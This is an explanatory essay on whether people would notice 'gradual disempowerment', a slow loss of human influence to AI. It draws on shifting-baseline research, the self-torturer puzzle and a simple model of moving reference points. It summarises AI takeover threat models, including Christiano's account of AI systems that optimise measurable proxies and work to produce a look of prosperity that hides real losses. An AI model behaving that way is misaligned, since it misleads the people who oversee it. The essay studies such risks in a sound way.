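# Noticing gradual disempowerment by AI: shifting baselines and AI-mediated perception

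## What gradual disempowerment is, and what noticing it would take

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), with no single moment of takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. That July they presented a shorter version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

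Most earlier writing about AI catastrophe imagined an abrupt event, in which a person misuses a powerful system or a system with its own goals seizes control. Gradual disempowerment requires neither. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and every handover to AI seemed sensible to the people making it. The obvious objection that people would notice and stop it depends on two separate claims, since people could notice the change without stopping it.

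### Why social systems serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system gives people what they want, and they apply the word to markets and governments as well as to AI. They argue that present-day societies are fairly well aligned, though nothing guarantees it. Part of this alignment comes from deliberate action, as people vote, strike, boycott firms and choose what to buy. The rest exists because economies, armies and ministries cannot run without human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep a great many people fed, schooled and more or less willing to cooperate.

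The paper illustrates the economy's dependence on people with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest, and the people who want it can buy it mainly because they are paid to work. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share has been around 60% for over a century, so the economy relies on people as both consumers and workers. A state also depends on people, since it needs their taxes and needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. A government funded by oil instead of taxes, known as a rentier state, has less need to listen to its people. Ideas depend on people too, and a creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to vanish along with them.

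If institutions no longer need people, both kinds of control weaken together. If AI does most of the work, households no longer get income from wages and a strike threatens no one. If government revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, the government gains little by educating citizens. Elections may continue, but the politicians voting on a bill may have relied on AI to draft it, advise them on it and tell them what the existing law is. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because firms that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the same pressure.

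Using one system to repair another can backfire too. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Households would be better off, but they would have less influence over the state, which would no longer need their taxes and would control their livelihood.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends heavily on the assumption that AI can replace people in nearly every role, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks. Economists commonly object that, because of comparative advantage, people can always find some work at some wage, however good the machines are. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, accepts the principle in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But he replies that hiring an unreliable person may cause more trouble than the work is worth, which is one reason nobody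 wants to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. If the economists are right in practice too, people will keep some real leverage, and there will be much less disempowerment to notice.

Kulveit and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that institutions' dependence on people, which keeps them serving human interests, is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. People know what a rigged election is like, but they have never experienced a state that holds fair elections and doesn't need its voters. The nearest case is an oil state, which still relies on people to staff its police.

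### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence over events shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy is nominally rich.

People can lose relative power without noticing, because the resources they direct can keep growing in absolute terms. Let $Y$ be the size of the economy and $h$ the share of it that people direct as earners, owners or voters. The absolute amount they direct is $H = hY$, which rises whenever the economy grows faster than the human share shrinks. If the economy grows tenfold while $h$ falls from 90% to 20%, $H$ still slightly more than doubles. These numbers are invented, and nobody yet knows how to measure $h$. A household sees its own part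 of $H$ in its bank account every month, but it has no comparable way to see $h$.

Prosperity might mask the shift in this way, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar outside the economy. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve while citizens lose the ability to influence policy. Their cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Wages could also hide the shift. In a simple model in the paper, which borrows from simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, AI takes over all remaining tasks within a fixed time, and wages first climb and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judged their position by their pay would therefore be reassured until it began to fall.

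People are surest to notice hardship, but it would then come late. In the interview highlights that Wilbin posted, Duvenaud describes a possibly long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy runs short, and people have to compete with machines for it. They might lose the competition for political power well before that.

*What failure looks like*, an earlier account of slow catastrophe by the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019), starts from measurement. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that someone can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, and much less good at reaching what those numbers stand for, such as actual safety or effective control over resources. Looking prosperous is easy to measure, so in his account AI systems would be working to produce that look. Masking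 the problem would then be partly a target, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a side effect of real growth. Christiano doubts that there would be a distinct point at which people agreed that things had failed. Much of the public would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, while intellectual elites would be unsure whether things were going well or badly.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts sudden, "decisive" catastrophes with an accumulative kind, in which smaller disruptions (manipulation, surveillance, economic instability) weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. That collapse would be obvious, whereas the 2025 scenario might never produce such an event. But Kasirzadeh depicts the build-up as a zigzag, with temporary recoveries along a worsening trend, so anyone who looked during a recovery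 could reasonably conclude that the danger was passing.

### The links in noticing

Noticing a slow social change takes several steps, and a failure at any of them is enough to prevent it:

1. The change leaves a trace.
2. Someone records the trace.
3. Someone compares the record with a baseline, the past or imagined state against which people judge the present.
4. People read the difference as a loss of influence.
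5. Enough people believe this for it to matter politically.
6. They come to believe it before the point of no return, the stage after which people could no longer regain the influence they had lost, even if they agreed to try.

A ministry's staff might let AI draft more of its regulations each year. The drafts and software logs can show this, but only if someone keeps them and counts how many regulations AI drafted. A figure of 60% means little until someone compares it with an earlier one, and the change looks much smaller against last year's 55% than against zero a decade ago. Officials may then truthfully describe the whole change as faster drafting. A few researchers may disagree and publish, but they still have to persuade voters while the ministry still employs people who can write a regulation without AI.

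A chain like this can fail even when every link is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links holds with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones held. The whole chain then holds with probability $0.9^6$, or about 53%. Journalists, statisticians and unions can each work through the first four links separately, and three observers whose failures are independent would raise the overall probability to about 78%. If all three rely on the same AI summaries of the same records, it may stay close to 53%. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether there is an independent vantage point, meaning a way of observing the trend whose errors do not share a cause with the trend or with the AI systems that report on it.

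The comparison with a baseline may be the weakest step in noticing disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of the systems they would like to measure, "we lack external reference points". There is no society of known alignment to compare with this one. They still propose a range of indicators of human influence, but they leave open two questions that these indicators depend on: how to tell AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them, and where the tipping points lie. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry in a narrower field, that control over military systems will shrink too subtly for anyone to detect it before people have ceded authority. The paper suggests that long-running studies might catch the trend earlier, but only as the concept itself becomes clearer.

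Timing is also hard to judge because people may not be able to tell whether disempowerment is still reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic means of restoring it. They think this could happen even if people survive and are wealthy. Delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise what has been delegated. If that is right, observers need to know whether anyone could take the work back, rather than how much has been handed over. That ability may leave no trace until someone tries to use it. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that nothing happens. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said the changes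 would eventually be impossible to roll back because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, who by then would include machines, would not want to.

### Seeing it and failing to stop it, or not minding

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", but their reason is mostly about coordination. Companies that grow rich by replacing people would use the money to influence policy and public opinion, so an attempt to protect people in one system would meet pressure from the others. The attempt could fail even if people saw the situation clearly. The paper adds only in its conclusion that the harms may be of a kind nobody can easily recognise in advance. The claim that people would fail to notice is therefore separate and needs its own evidence.

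Duvenaud's favourite cases are about action too. In Wilbin's highlights, he says that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections, mostly knew the entrepreneurs and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also mentions to 80,000 Hours world wars that everyone can see coming, and companies whose staff can see them growing more bureaucratic. These are quick examples from a conversation, and he hedges his account of the aristocracy's finances. The aristocracy case also seems less clear than he makes it. Landowners could certainly see the mills going up, but the example doesn't establish the fourth link in the chain, which is whether they understood that the mills meant the end of their pre-eminence while they could still do something about it.

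Better statistics help people who have not noticed gradual disempowerment, but people who have noticed it and cannot agree on a response need something like a treaty or a law that also binds their competitors.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues the opposite in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He finds it implausible that societies would not reflect on their own condition, and he objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance and conflict almost entirely. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12, and lists present-day equivalents such as hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and the Writers Guild of America's fight for rules on AI. These cases are good evidence that people notice when a machine threatens their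 trade, but weaker evidence that they would notice a loss spread thinly over everybody while incomes rose. Jedlička also admits that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, so they fit Duvenaud's picture of people who saw what was happening and could not stop it about as well as they fit Jedlička's.

People might also notice their disempowerment and not mind it. According to 80,000 Hours, some readers of the 2025 paper thought its scenarios were likely and not necessarily undesirable. Someone who understands that influence is passing to AI, and prefers the comfort, has not missed anything. Duvenaud answers that existing people should get to make that choice, and that unchecked competition would prevent them from making it. But acceptance and failure to notice are hard to tell apart from outside, because neither leads to protest and a survey of satisfaction alone would not distinguish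 them.

### The argument in numbered premises

Set out so that one can test it, the case that people would miss the loss runs as follows:

1. Each step, taken singly, passes as acceptable.
2. The standard of comparison moves, so people judge the present against a recent past that had already changed.
3. The instruments that would show the total change, such as news, surveys, statistics and research, run through AI.
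4. No independent vantage point remains.

Therefore the loss passes the point of no return unrecognised.

The argument needs both its claims about people's judgement and its claims about the evidence. If people's standards drifted but a set of fixed measurements survived, someone could still use them to show how much had changed in total. If AI ran every instrument but reported accurately, premise 3 could be true without any harm resulting. The harm requires a further assumption, that the AI systems err in the same direction or that nobody could tell if they did. Duvenaud thinks AI could instead help people see what is happening. He told 80,000 Hours that the biggest reason for hope is systems that are truly aligned with their users and able to forecast and warn. He worries that governments would keep such systems for themselves and leave everyone else with weakened versions.

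The word "unrecognised" also needs care, because the conclusion is already false if it means that nobody sees the danger. Six researchers described it in print in 2025, and in October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented it to a general audience. But it is much easier to forecast that people could lose influence than to find evidence that they are losing it now, and people who share the forecast may still disagree for years about whether it has begun to come true.

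## How each small step comes to seem normal

Anyone who argues that people won't notice losing their influence has to explain why they would accept each step towards it. The usual explanation is the story of a frog that sits in slowly warming water until it boils, though real frogs try to get out when the water becomes uncomfortably hot. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) call the story apocryphal in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, but think something like it is true of people. The story also fails to distinguish at least four mechanisms, one of which can make people more alert.

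### Four mechanisms behind one story

Creeping normality is the acceptance of a large change because it arrives in steps too small to provoke objection. Jared Diamond, an American geographer, used the idea in his 2005 book *Collapse* to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last tree. He suspected that the forest vanished so slowly, over decades, that nobody ever had to decide to get rid of it. Archaeologists dispute much of his history of the island, so the example is useful as an illustration but weak as evidence. Newspaper editors could similarly let AI suggest headlines, later let it write summaries, and eventually let it choose the front page, even though they might well have refused all three changes if they had been proposed together at the start.

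In normalization of deviance, people come to accept departures from a standard they have already set. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart just after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in those joints after earlier flights, though the design allowed for none. But each time a shuttle returned safely despite the damage, that seemed to be evidence that the standard was too strict, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

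A hospital's handbook might require a doctor to read every letter that AI writes to a patient. On busy days doctors sign a few unread, no patient comes to harm, and after a year hardly anyone reads them. An inspector can catch this by comparing the handbook with what the doctors do. The newspaper's editors never wrote down that a person must choose the front page, so an inspector there would have no rule to compare with what the editors do. A lot of the influence that people could lose to AI also has no written rule protecting it, because nobody thought one was necessary.

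People are less likely to object to a change when it happens in small steps. Objections that do arise fade as people's standard of comparison shifts, and this can happen even after a large, sudden change. Psychologists have long known that people judge things against what they have recently experienced, so a cool room feels warm to someone who has just come in from the snow. Residents of a town that loses its only newspaper overnight will probably complain, but ten years later they may judge the local news against the coverage they have had since the paper closed.

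The remaining mechanism is a shift in what people count as an example of something. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 21 Harvard students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same thing happened when the experimenters warned participants of the change, told them to be consistent, paid them for consistency, or made the change abruptly. It also happened when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

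This widening of a concept can work against complacency. Suppose new laws ended the most blatant losses of control, such as AI systems that refuse people a benefit and leave them no human to appeal to. People may then start to count milder cases as losses, such as an official who nearly always follows the AI's recommendation, and might even believe that nothing had improved.

But that happens only if clear cases become rare, and under gradual disempowerment they would presumably become more common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more frequent in another study, participants became less willing to call a given dot blue. By analogy, people who see large losses of control all around them might stop counting the small ones. If decisions that people really make for themselves become rare, though, people may start to count an official clicking "approve" on an AI's draft as a human decision.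 A survey that asked officials how many decisions people still make would then understate the decline. This extrapolates a long way from coloured dots, but it suggests that whether a concept widens or narrows depends on what people are counting.

Whether people widen a concept as examples of it become rare also depends on whether anyone tells them when they are wrong. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot task with 51 usable participants and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants widened their concept of blue, as before. When the same people learned after every dot whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a dot blue and missed more of the rare blue ones. Citizens wondering whether they have lost influence get no such feedback. Someone who supervises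 an AI system may get plenty, because colleagues complain about each false alarm, and could therefore be prone to let the AI's rare errors through.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question how general the effect is. In experiments they cite, it appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that social expectations play a part. They also trained a small neural network on a comparable sorting task, and it made the opposite error, recognising only 61% of the cases in the rarer category. So people's extra alertness to rare cases, where it exists, may be lost if they leave the sorting to software.

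### Steps worth taking on a road nobody would choose

The mechanisms so far involve some failure of memory, attention or consistency. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a person who could remember everything, know all the facts and still end up in a terrible state. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (no current) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week he may try all the settings, but then he must return to his own and decide whether to move up by one. If he does, he gets $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

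The increments are so small that he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Moving up therefore seems to cost him nothing and earn him $10,000, this week and every other week. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be at 0 again. Writing $\prec$ for "is less preferred than", his preferences form a loop:

$$0 \prec 1 \prec 2 \prec \dots \prec 999 \prec 1000 \prec 0$$

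He can't pick the best setting from a loop like this, because whichever setting he picks, he prefers another one.

The case is science fiction, but Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way, such as when they take one more bite of food. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou extends the puzzle to groups. A community that values both its health and its luxuries can pollute itself into serious illness, even if all its members want the same things, because one more month of pollution makes no noticeable difference to anyone's health. This adds an important point to the case for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues base largely on competition between firms and between states. A government with no rivals could still hand one more task to AI every month, save money each time, and end up with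 a ministry that nobody in the country knows how to run.

Some philosophers answer Quinn by denying that every step can be imperceptible. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, point out that if the wearer feels no discomfort at 0, and every setting feels exactly like the one before it, then she feels no discomfort at 1,000 either. So at least one step must change how she feels. She could find out where by trying each setting many times and recording how it feels. In their example, she reports no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% of the time at setting 11, and slight discomfort the rest of the time. She would probably never notice that difference by comparing the two settings once, but she could see it in her records.

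One can repair the puzzle by admitting that some steps hurt slightly more and insisting that $10,000 is worth it every time. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that this reasoning depends on a common shortcut, in which people treat a small difference as no difference at all. They adapt an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Suppose an employer scores three job applicants on intelligence and experience:

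| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer ignores any one-point gap and otherwise cares most about intelligence. X and Y look equally intelligent, so X wins on experience, and Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z is two points more intelligent than X, which is too much to ignore, so Z beats X and the preferences are circular. The self-torturer likewise ignores the pain in every weekly choice, then finds it decisive when he compares 1,000 with 0. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational person who noticed this would revise some of the weekly preferences.

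If so, there ought to be a best place to stop. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, gives this answer on behalf of standard choice theory. Let $M(n)$ be the value to the wearer of his money at setting $n$, and $P(n)$ the badness of the pain. At first each extra payment outweighs the extra pain. As he gets richer, another $10,000 means less to him, until the extra pain of one more step outweighs the payment. The difference $M(n) - P(n)$ therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and he should stop at the peak. Economists reason the same way when they work out how much pollution a society should allow.

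Budolfson doubts that this would help anyone wearing the device. A person doesn't learn from a few minutes at a setting what it is like to live for years with that much pain or that much money. The wearer would learn it only gradually, and even at the peak he couldn't tell that he had reached it.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman object to the orthodox answers for a different reason. The wearer may care only about how she feels now, in which case it doesn't matter to her that she would describe two settings slightly differently over many trials. They also give an example with no tipping point. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer, a smoker faces the same choice about the next cigarette however many she has already had, and orthodox theory seems to allow only smoking forever or never starting.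 Handovers to AI might sometimes be like that. If each one carried an independent 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, none would look worse than the last, but the chance of at least one such mistake in a hundred handovers would be about 63%.

Other philosophers accept the wearer's weekly preferences but think the wearer should act against them at some point. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold, in different versions, that it can be rational to make a plan and stick to it even when a further step looks attractive. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a plan may be unnecessary. Someone with a memo to finish can surf the web for one more second without missing the deadline, and there is no particular second at which she must stop. She only has to stop often enough, or soon enough, to finish the memo. Andreou suggests sorting the outcomes into broad categories such as "great" and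 "terrible". A rational person would then avoid a terrible outcome when a great one was available, even if the next step is always slightly preferable.

Unlike pain, influence can be lost without anyone feeling it, though the loss may be measurable. This strengthens some of the replies. Keeping a record is clearly useful, and the objection that the wearer cares only about her present feelings has much less force, because a ministry that can no longer write a regulation without AI has lost that ability whether or not anyone there feels different. A running total also makes it harder to keep treating each small loss as zero.

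Finding the best stopping point requires measurement, but someone would also have to decide how much influence a cheaper or better service is worth. Budolfson's doubts apply even more strongly here, because the self-torturer can try the high settings before he moves, while no society can give up its influence temporarily to see what that is like.

Plans, and to some extent Andreou's categories, work only if people can tell how far they have gone. The dial in Quinn's example is numbered, so the wearer could resolve to stop at 15 and would know when he got there. Societies could also set stopping points in advance, but only for things they have learned to measure. Tenenbaum and Raffman's advice requires the least information, since people could follow it by turning down a worthwhile handover from time to time, but it doesn't specify how many refusals would be enough.

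Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia. He has forgotten the earlier steps, believes his pain comes from an accident, and doesn't expect more offers. He seems reasonable each time he takes the money, but he ends up in the same agony. A society that kept no record of what its people used to decide for themselves would be in much the same position.

### How quickly people stop remarking on a change

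Climate researchers have measured how fast people's sense of normal changes. Moore and colleagues used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week and compared the counts with local temperatures, measured against a fixed 1981–1990 baseline. Some places and seasons had warmed a good deal since then, while others had barely changed or had cooled, so the researchers could check whether people who had lived with an unusual temperature for years still talked about it as much as people who were new to it.

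In the coldest quarter of the data, people at first commented more on the weather when a week was 3°C colder than the reference, but they no longer did so in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. The extra comments faded even sooner in hot and humid conditions, although those estimates are less precise. Moore and colleagues infer that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Their standard therefore shifts much faster than one generation replaces the next, and that replacement can shift it further.

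People seem to have stopped talking about these temperatures even though they still minded them. To test whether people had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of continuous exposure.

The team then applied the moving baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. In these simulations, the United States warms enormously by 2100 compared with 1981–2010. But the typical year is only slightly warm compared with what people would be used to by then, and on average 26% of years seem cooler than expected.

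A drop in posts shows that people talk less about something, but they may still notice it. The study covers ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues say that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires. They also call the connection with people's beliefs about climate change "not straightforward", although a preliminary regression linked belief in a county to recent anomalies, even after controlling for total warming. The public has still heard about global warming, largely because meteorologists kept thermometer records, which don't change with people's expectations.

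The comparison with influence is also inexact because humid heat makes people miserable even when they think it normal, whereas a loss of influence might not affect their mood for years, particularly if they were getting richer. If it did, they might feel the vague unease that Christiano predicted without connecting it to anything in particular.

People can also look at a record of a gradual trend and not be impressed by it. Liu, Snell and colleagues found in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) that the same trend looks more serious when each year gets a plain yes or no. They showed 799 people a graph about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake. Some saw the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, while others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs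 in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, and those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had not seen any temperatures. The difference in impact ratings appeared again with data from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

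In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether the data contained a point of pronounced change. The underlying rate of change was constant in every graph, yet 73% of those who saw the lake graph reported such a point, against 56% of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, the people who reported one rated the impact higher. The researchers also built a statistical model to detect sudden shifts as well as the data allow, and it tended to make the same mistake, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the illusion.

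This suggests a way to help the public notice a loss of influence. "The ministry wrote no law without AI this year" would probably strike people more than a rise from 91% to 94% in the share of laws with AI-drafted passages. But readers may come away believing in a sudden break that never happened. The temperature graphs also had an effect, since people who saw them in a separate experiment thought climate change had a greater impact than people who saw no data did. All these participants saw 80 years of data at once, unlike someone living through a slow change.

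### A model of the moving reference

A small model makes it clearer when a moving standard can hide a loss. Suppose that human influence starts at 100 points and falls by $d$ points every year. People compare it with a reference level, which also starts at 100. Each year the reference closes a fraction $a$ of the gap between itself and the level of influence the year before. Write $I_t$ for influence in year $t$, $R_t$ for the reference, and $G_t = R_t - I_t$ for the felt gap, meaning how much worse things seem than normal. Then

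$$R_t = R_{t-1} - a\,(R_{t-1} - I_{t-1}), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1} - d$$

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$G_t = (1-a)\,G_{t-1} + d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G_t = \frac{d}{a}\left(1-(1-a)^t\right).$$

The felt gap grows at first, then levels off at $d/a$. At that size, the reference falls as fast as influence does, by $d$ points a year, so things stop seeming to get worse.

If $d = 2$ and $a = 0.25$, the felt gap rises towards 8 and never exceeds it. People who raise the alarm only when things seem 10 points worse than normal will never raise it, even after 30 years, when 60 points have been lost. Someone who had written down the starting level and compared every year with it would have seen a 10-point drop in year 5.

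The value of $a$ is an assumption, though a plausible one. In this model the reference is a weighted average of past levels, which are on average $1/a$ years old, so $a = 0.25$ means that people compare the present with levels from about four years ago. That falls within the two to eight years that Moore and colleagues found for weather. Nobody has estimated the figure for influence over institutions, and it could be quite different.

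A slightly faster loss is enough to set off the alarm. With $d = 3$, the felt gap approaches 12 and passes the alarm level of 10 in year 7. The table varies only the speed of loss, keeping $a = 0.25$ and the alarm at 10.

| Points lost per year | Felt gap settles at | Alarm with a fixed baseline | Alarm with the moving reference | Points lost by the later alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | year 5 | never | no alarm |
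| 2.6 | 10.4 | year 4 | year 12 | 31 |
| 3 | 12 | year 4 | year 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | year 2 | year 3 | 15 |

People never react if the loss is slower than $d = a \times 10$, or 2.5 points a year. Above that rate, the faster the loss, the less they have lost by the time they react. Losing all 100 points at 2.5 points a year would take 40 years, so with these numbers a moving standard could hide a complete and steady loss of influence only if it took at least that long. If people forgot twice as fast, or put up with a felt gap of 20 before complaining, the minimum would be 20 years.

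Real changes are seldom so smooth, and uneven changes are easier to notice. Suppose influence repeatedly falls by 6 points in one year and then stays level for two, still averaging a loss of 2 points a year. The felt gap now jumps with every drop and passes the alarm threshold of 10 in year 10, which it never does when the decline is steady. AI tends to arrive in such jumps, when a company releases a new system or an employer announces that it will use one.

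Pauses have the opposite effect. If a loss of 3 points a year stops just after the alarm in year 7, the felt gap drops from 10.4 to 7.8 within a year, although nobody has recovered any of the 21 points. People who wanted to act would have to do so while the loss still felt new. The temporary recoveries in Kasirzadeh's zigzag would make it harder to notice for the same reason.

Whether a shifting standard hides a loss therefore depends on how fast the loss happens, and the fast progress of AI counts against the idea that people would simply get used to it. The climate has warmed over many decades, while AI has changed noticeably within the two to eight years that people seem to take to reset their sense of what is normal. If disempowerment happens within ten or twenty years, this mechanism alone gives little reason to expect people to miss it, unless they forget much faster or tolerate much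 more than the model assumes.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a faster loss leaves less time to respond, and an alarm in year 3 is of little use if the point of no return comes in year 2. Second, $d$ is the speed at which people lose influence, which may be much lower than the speed at which AI improves. A ministry can buy a very capable system in an afternoon, but the last official who could do the work without it might not retire for fifteen years.

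## How newcomers take the present as their standard

People who live through a change can compare the present with what came before, even if they stop doing so. An official who joins a ministry after AI has begun to draft its regulations has never seen the work done differently, so she can think AI drafting is normal without having forgotten or overlooked anything. Generational baseline shift happens when people who take the present state as normal replace people who remember an earlier one. The idea comes from fisheries research, and most of the evidence for it concerns how people view nature.

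### Two kinds of forgetting

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, that scientists in his field take the fish stocks they find at the start of their careers as the baseline and measure later losses against it. The next generation starts from smaller stocks and does the same. If a stock halves during each of three successive careers, each scientist correctly reports a loss of 50%, while the total loss is 87.5%.

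In 2009 the conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and three colleagues distinguished two ways baselines can shift. In generational amnesia, people who knew the earlier state die or leave without passing on what they knew. In personal amnesia, people who saw the earlier state come to believe it was much like the present.

Papworth and colleagues also set two conditions for showing that a baseline has shifted. A real change must have occurred, and people's perceptions must differ by age or experience in the direction expected from that change. Without evidence of a real change, older people who say the fish used to be bigger may only be nostalgic. Psychologists call such a false recollection a memory illusion.

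If the fish did shrink but young and old describe the past in the same way, the young may have learned the history, or the old may have forgotten it. Comparing age groups cannot show which happened, so personal amnesia is hard to detect without a record of the fish's size. Similarly, if officials aged 25 and 60 agreed in a survey about how much ministers used to decide for themselves, their agreement would be reassuring only if it matched the ministry's files.

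### What fishers remembered and what cameras recorded

In 2005 the marine scientist Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They asked which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful but were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species as young ones, and four times as many sites. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

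Older fishers have had more days on which to set a record, so their best-day figures would probably be higher even if the sea had never changed. But that can hardly explain a factor of 25, and it doesn't affect what young fishers believed about the past. The researchers also found no sign that losses had slowed for the younger generations, so young fishers were apparently seeing a decline of their own, from a much lower starting point. People with a shifted baseline may therefore be well aware that things are getting worse while badly underestimating how far things have already gone.

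For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) measured 1,275 fish in photographs taken in Key West, Florida, from 1956 to 2007. She took the most recent pictures herself. The earlier ones came from a professional photographer who, for decades, photographed the largest fish that charter boat passengers caught each day. The crews hung the fish on display boards whose height had not changed by 2007, so she could use them as a scale.

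The average trophy shrank from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. Large groupers made up two-thirds of the displayed catch by weight in the late 1950s, but by 2007 small snappers made up 72% of the fish displayed. Bans on landing some of the biggest species explain part of the drop, but the drop was still significant when McClenachan left those species out. Yet a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout, in 2007 dollars, and the number of trips and of passengers per trip showed no significant trend between 1982 and 2006.

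McClenachan takes this as a sign that the customers' baseline had shifted. She may be right, but she measured fish and prices and did not ask anyone what they expected to catch. Tourists may pay mainly for a day at sea, and a boat costs about the same to run whatever its passengers catch. The study is very good evidence that a large change occurred, but only suggestive evidence of how people perceived it.

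It also shows how easily a record can start too late. Scientific data on these reef fish began in 1979, and an earlier analysis starting from that year found several stocks holding steady at a low level. Even the 1950s photographs don't show an untouched reef, because boats had fished commercially for sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and for large groupers since at least the 1880s. Statistics on AI-drafted laws that began in 2026 could mislead in the same way, even if they were accurate.

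### How common the effect is

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people of different ages saw environmental change. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 measures (71% of the total and 86% of those with a clear result), younger people did in 9, and 13 were unclear. The pattern was stronger for fish and other depleted resources (22 of 23 clear results) than for climate change (24 of 31).

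These figures count results without regard to their size or statistical significance, so a small, doubtful study counts as much as a large one. People in every study were also surveyed only once, so differences between age groups might reflect some other difference between the generations. Soga and Gaston acknowledge both problems and add that fisheries researchers who looked for the effect without finding it may never have published. About 80% of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others whose work depends directly on nature, and office workers may not resemble them.

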